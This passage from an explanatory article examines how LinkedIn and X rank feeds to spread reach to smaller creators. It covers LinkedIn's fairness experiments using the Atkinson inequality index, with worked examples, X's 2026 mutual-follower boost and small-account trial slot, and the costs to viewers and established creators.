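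LinkedIn reduced the problem by measuring the feedback viewers gave. One of its measures, "first likes given", counted how often someone liked a post that had no likes yet. Comparing viewers is more reliable because a viewer moved to the new ranking gets an entire feed ordered by it, and the posts compete for that viewer's attention as they would after a full launch. If viewers with the new ranking give 12 first likes per thousand visits and the others give 10, creators as a group should receive more first likes once everybody has the new ranking.

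Even this measure can exaggerate the effect. A post can receive only one first like, so when a viewer with the new ranking gives it, no one else can, including viewers in the comparison group. With enough viewers on the new ranking, posts without likes would start to run out, as intended, but the test would then overstate the rise in first likes per viewer.

The 5% rise in creators returning to post is harder to interpret. A creator's audience normally includes some viewers with the new ranking and some without, so no creator experiences the full change. According to Packt, LinkedIn tried to account for this with a statistical method based on the links between members. That approach is reasonable, but the 5% is an estimate of the full change's effect rather than a simple count from two separate groups.

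### Catching inequality that an average hides

LinkedIn also looked for product changes that unintentionally widened gaps between users. An ordinary test compares averages, and an average can rise even when most people are worse off. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company added the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, to its tests and applied it to thousands of them over more than a year.

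The Atkinson index is one of the measures that Twitter's researchers considered and rejected in favour of top shares. For n people with amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, it is

A = 1 − [mean of xᵢ^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε)) / [mean of xᵢ]

for any ε other than 1. It is 0 if everybody has the same amount and rises with inequality. The number ε (epsilon) expresses how much the person using the index dislikes inequality. At ε = 0, the index is always 0, because such a person cares only about the total.

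With ε = 0.5, calculating the index means averaging the square roots of the amounts, squaring that average, dividing by the ordinary mean, and subtracting the result from 1. If one member visits LinkedIn 4 times a month and another visits 9 times, the square roots are 2 and 3, which average 2.5, and 2.5² is 6.25. The mean number of visits is 6.5, so the index is 1 − 6.25/6.5, or about 0.04.

Now suppose a new feature changes their visits to 1 and 16. The mean rises by 31%, to 8.5, so the feature would look like a big success in an ordinary test. But the roots are now 1 and 4, which also average 2.5, so the index is 1 − 6.25/8.5, or about 0.26. Someone with this ε would be just as happy if both members visited 6.25 times, the same as before the change. By that standard, the feature has achieved nothing, since the higher total exactly makes up for the greater inequality.

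The weakness of the index is that somebody has to choose ε. Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest asking decision-makers to imagine a site with a million sessions a week, 95% of them by one half of its members, and to say how many sessions they would give up to get a 70/30 split. Someone who would accept a total of 900,000 sessions but no fewer has an ε of about 0.22, while someone with an ε of 0.5 would accept as few as about 750,000. Two managers could therefore look at the same test and disagree about whether to launch the feature without either being mistaken.

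If a change raises the index by 0.01, a person whose preferences match the company's chosen ε would rather give up about 1% of sessions than launch the change.

This index was more practical for LinkedIn than top shares because many tests cover only part of the membership, and the Atkinson index for the whole site can be calculated from figures for its parts. Suppose there are three equally large groups, whose members visit 1, 16 and 25 times a month. LinkedIn tests a feature on the two active groups, and the middle group's visits rise from 16 to 25. Inequality disappears within the test, but the index for the whole site rises slightly, from 0.206 to 0.209, because the members left out are now further behind.

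Each month a LinkedIn team picked the tests with the largest effects on inequality and met the people who had run them. The effects were often unintended. For example, another team wanted to promote a feature without hurting the rest of the site. The promotion did no harm on average, but it increased inequality in engagement, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

Other changes reduced inequality. Alerts that told job seekers about a vacancy within minutes helped people with weak professional networks, who were less likely to hear about it from a friend. The alerts also spread applications more evenly among vacancies. A version of the app for slow connections helped the least active members. Saint-Jacques and colleagues scrambled the published figures for the job alerts to keep them confidential, so those figures show only the direction of the effects.

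Most of these examples concern how much people use LinkedIn, not how many people see their posts. A feature can bring inactive members back to read without gaining them an audience. The index works equally well on views or likes received, but interference would then distort a test on creators' views. In the example of the ten creators, each boosted creator gets 120 views and each of the others gets 80, so the index is 0 within both groups. Comparing the two indexes shows no effect on inequality, although the boost has opened a gap between the groups.

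### X's boost for people who follow each other

In July 2026, X updated its algorithm to show people's posts more often to mutual followers. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, called the change "a small tweak", Hutchinson reported. Bier said X had noticed that the algorithm was missing data on mutual followers, so strangers filled the replies to people's posts, which felt "like a battleground". Bier also hoped the change would help groups form around shared interests.

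By August, Bier, who was no longer X's head of product, was describing a larger adjustment. He said in a comment added to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that X had given its reply prediction a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code published that month has only the fourfold increase in the weight of a reply. X may have changed the setting in between, or Bier may have been comparing it with an older weight. The published number is the better source for the code, and the claim about ragebait is best treated as the company's own.

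Some users noticed a difference at once. thezvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, counted the first 300 posts in one feed and found that 37% came from followed accounts, up from 27% in April. Others said their feeds were now 90% people they followed, or only mutuals, and a few missed seeing posts from strangers. These are single feeds on single days, and X had made other changes since April, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that many people reported a sudden shift at the same time.

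The update's effect on concentration depends on whose posts were displaced by posts from mutuals. Some probably came from celebrities, who follow back few of their fans, and others from newcomers with no mutual followers. The update probably moved attention from the most popular accounts towards mid-sized ones and did nothing for the smallest, except those that followed their few followers back.

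### A trial audience for new posts

X has a separate rule for accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. According to a summary of its code from early December, the feed can test a new original post from such an account by showing it to strangers in about the 16th place. X uses early likes to choose which new post gets that place. A post stops being eligible once it is two hours old or has 200 views. Since the December update, X tests these posts only on people who read the post's language, which might exclude posts that contain only a picture or emojis.

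The cutoff of 50,000 followers is a generous definition of a small account. It does exclude accounts of the size people were used to seeing, since the typical post in Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023 came from an account with about 93,000 followers. But it also groups people who have 40 followers with people who have 40,000.

Choosing posts by their early likes then favours some of that group over others. Suppose that within half an hour a tenth of an author's followers see a post, and 2% of those who see it like it. An author with 1,000 followers gets 100 views and two likes, which makes the post a good candidate. An author with 50 followers gets five views and probably no likes. An author with 5,000 followers gets 500 views, so the post has already passed the 200-view limit and left the trial. On these invented numbers, the rule works best for accounts that already have a modest,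 loyal following. It has no way to identify a good post that no one has liked yet.

The trial is also too short to give a post much reach by itself. X's other way of showing posts to strangers requires 32 likes, so a post would need likes from 16% of the people who saw it to qualify within 200 views. After the trial, the post still has to compete on predicted engagement.

X could improve the trial by reserving some of these places for randomly chosen posts without any likes. This would give the smallest accounts a chance to be seen. It would also help X judge the quality of posts its system doesn't normally show, which it can't learn from posts selected for their early success.

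### What viewers and established creators give up

One extra post in a feed of about 35 does little harm to the viewer, who can scroll past it in a second if it is dull. The harm grows with the number of extra posts and with how poor they are. Larger bonuses would also promote posts the viewer is less likely to enjoy, so the fact that LinkedIn moved 8% of the top creators' feedback to others without harming viewers is little evidence that it could do the same with 50%.

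Spam is a more serious difficulty, because a rule that helps accounts with no followers and posts with no likes also helps spammers, who can create both in bulk. If a spammer opened 1,000 accounts and got 200 views for one post from each, the total would be 200,000 views without any real followers. X's use of early likes makes this harder, though the spammer can also use the 1,000 accounts to like the posts. Such defences also make it harder for newcomers to gain reach, because the easiest way to recognise a trustworthy account is by its history, which a newcomer doesn't have.

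Established creators lose the views that others gain, and may put in less effort as a result. In the model by Chen and colleagues, a platform that doesn't pay creators can reward the most able ones only with reach. How much they would cut back in practice probably depends on how much they lose. Someone with 10,000 reactions a month seems unlikely to stop posting because they lost 800 of them, and LinkedIn expected that its top members wouldn't notice the loss.

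Reducing a large account's reach doesn't guarantee that smaller accounts gain any. thezvi recounts a complaint by the statistician Nate Silver that a New York Times post about Iran showed 94 likes and 33 reposts after 45 minutes, although the newspaper had 53 million followers. Bier replied that the article was behind a paywall and would naturally rank lower. The readers the post didn't reach may have been looking at posts by other famous accounts that provoked more replies.
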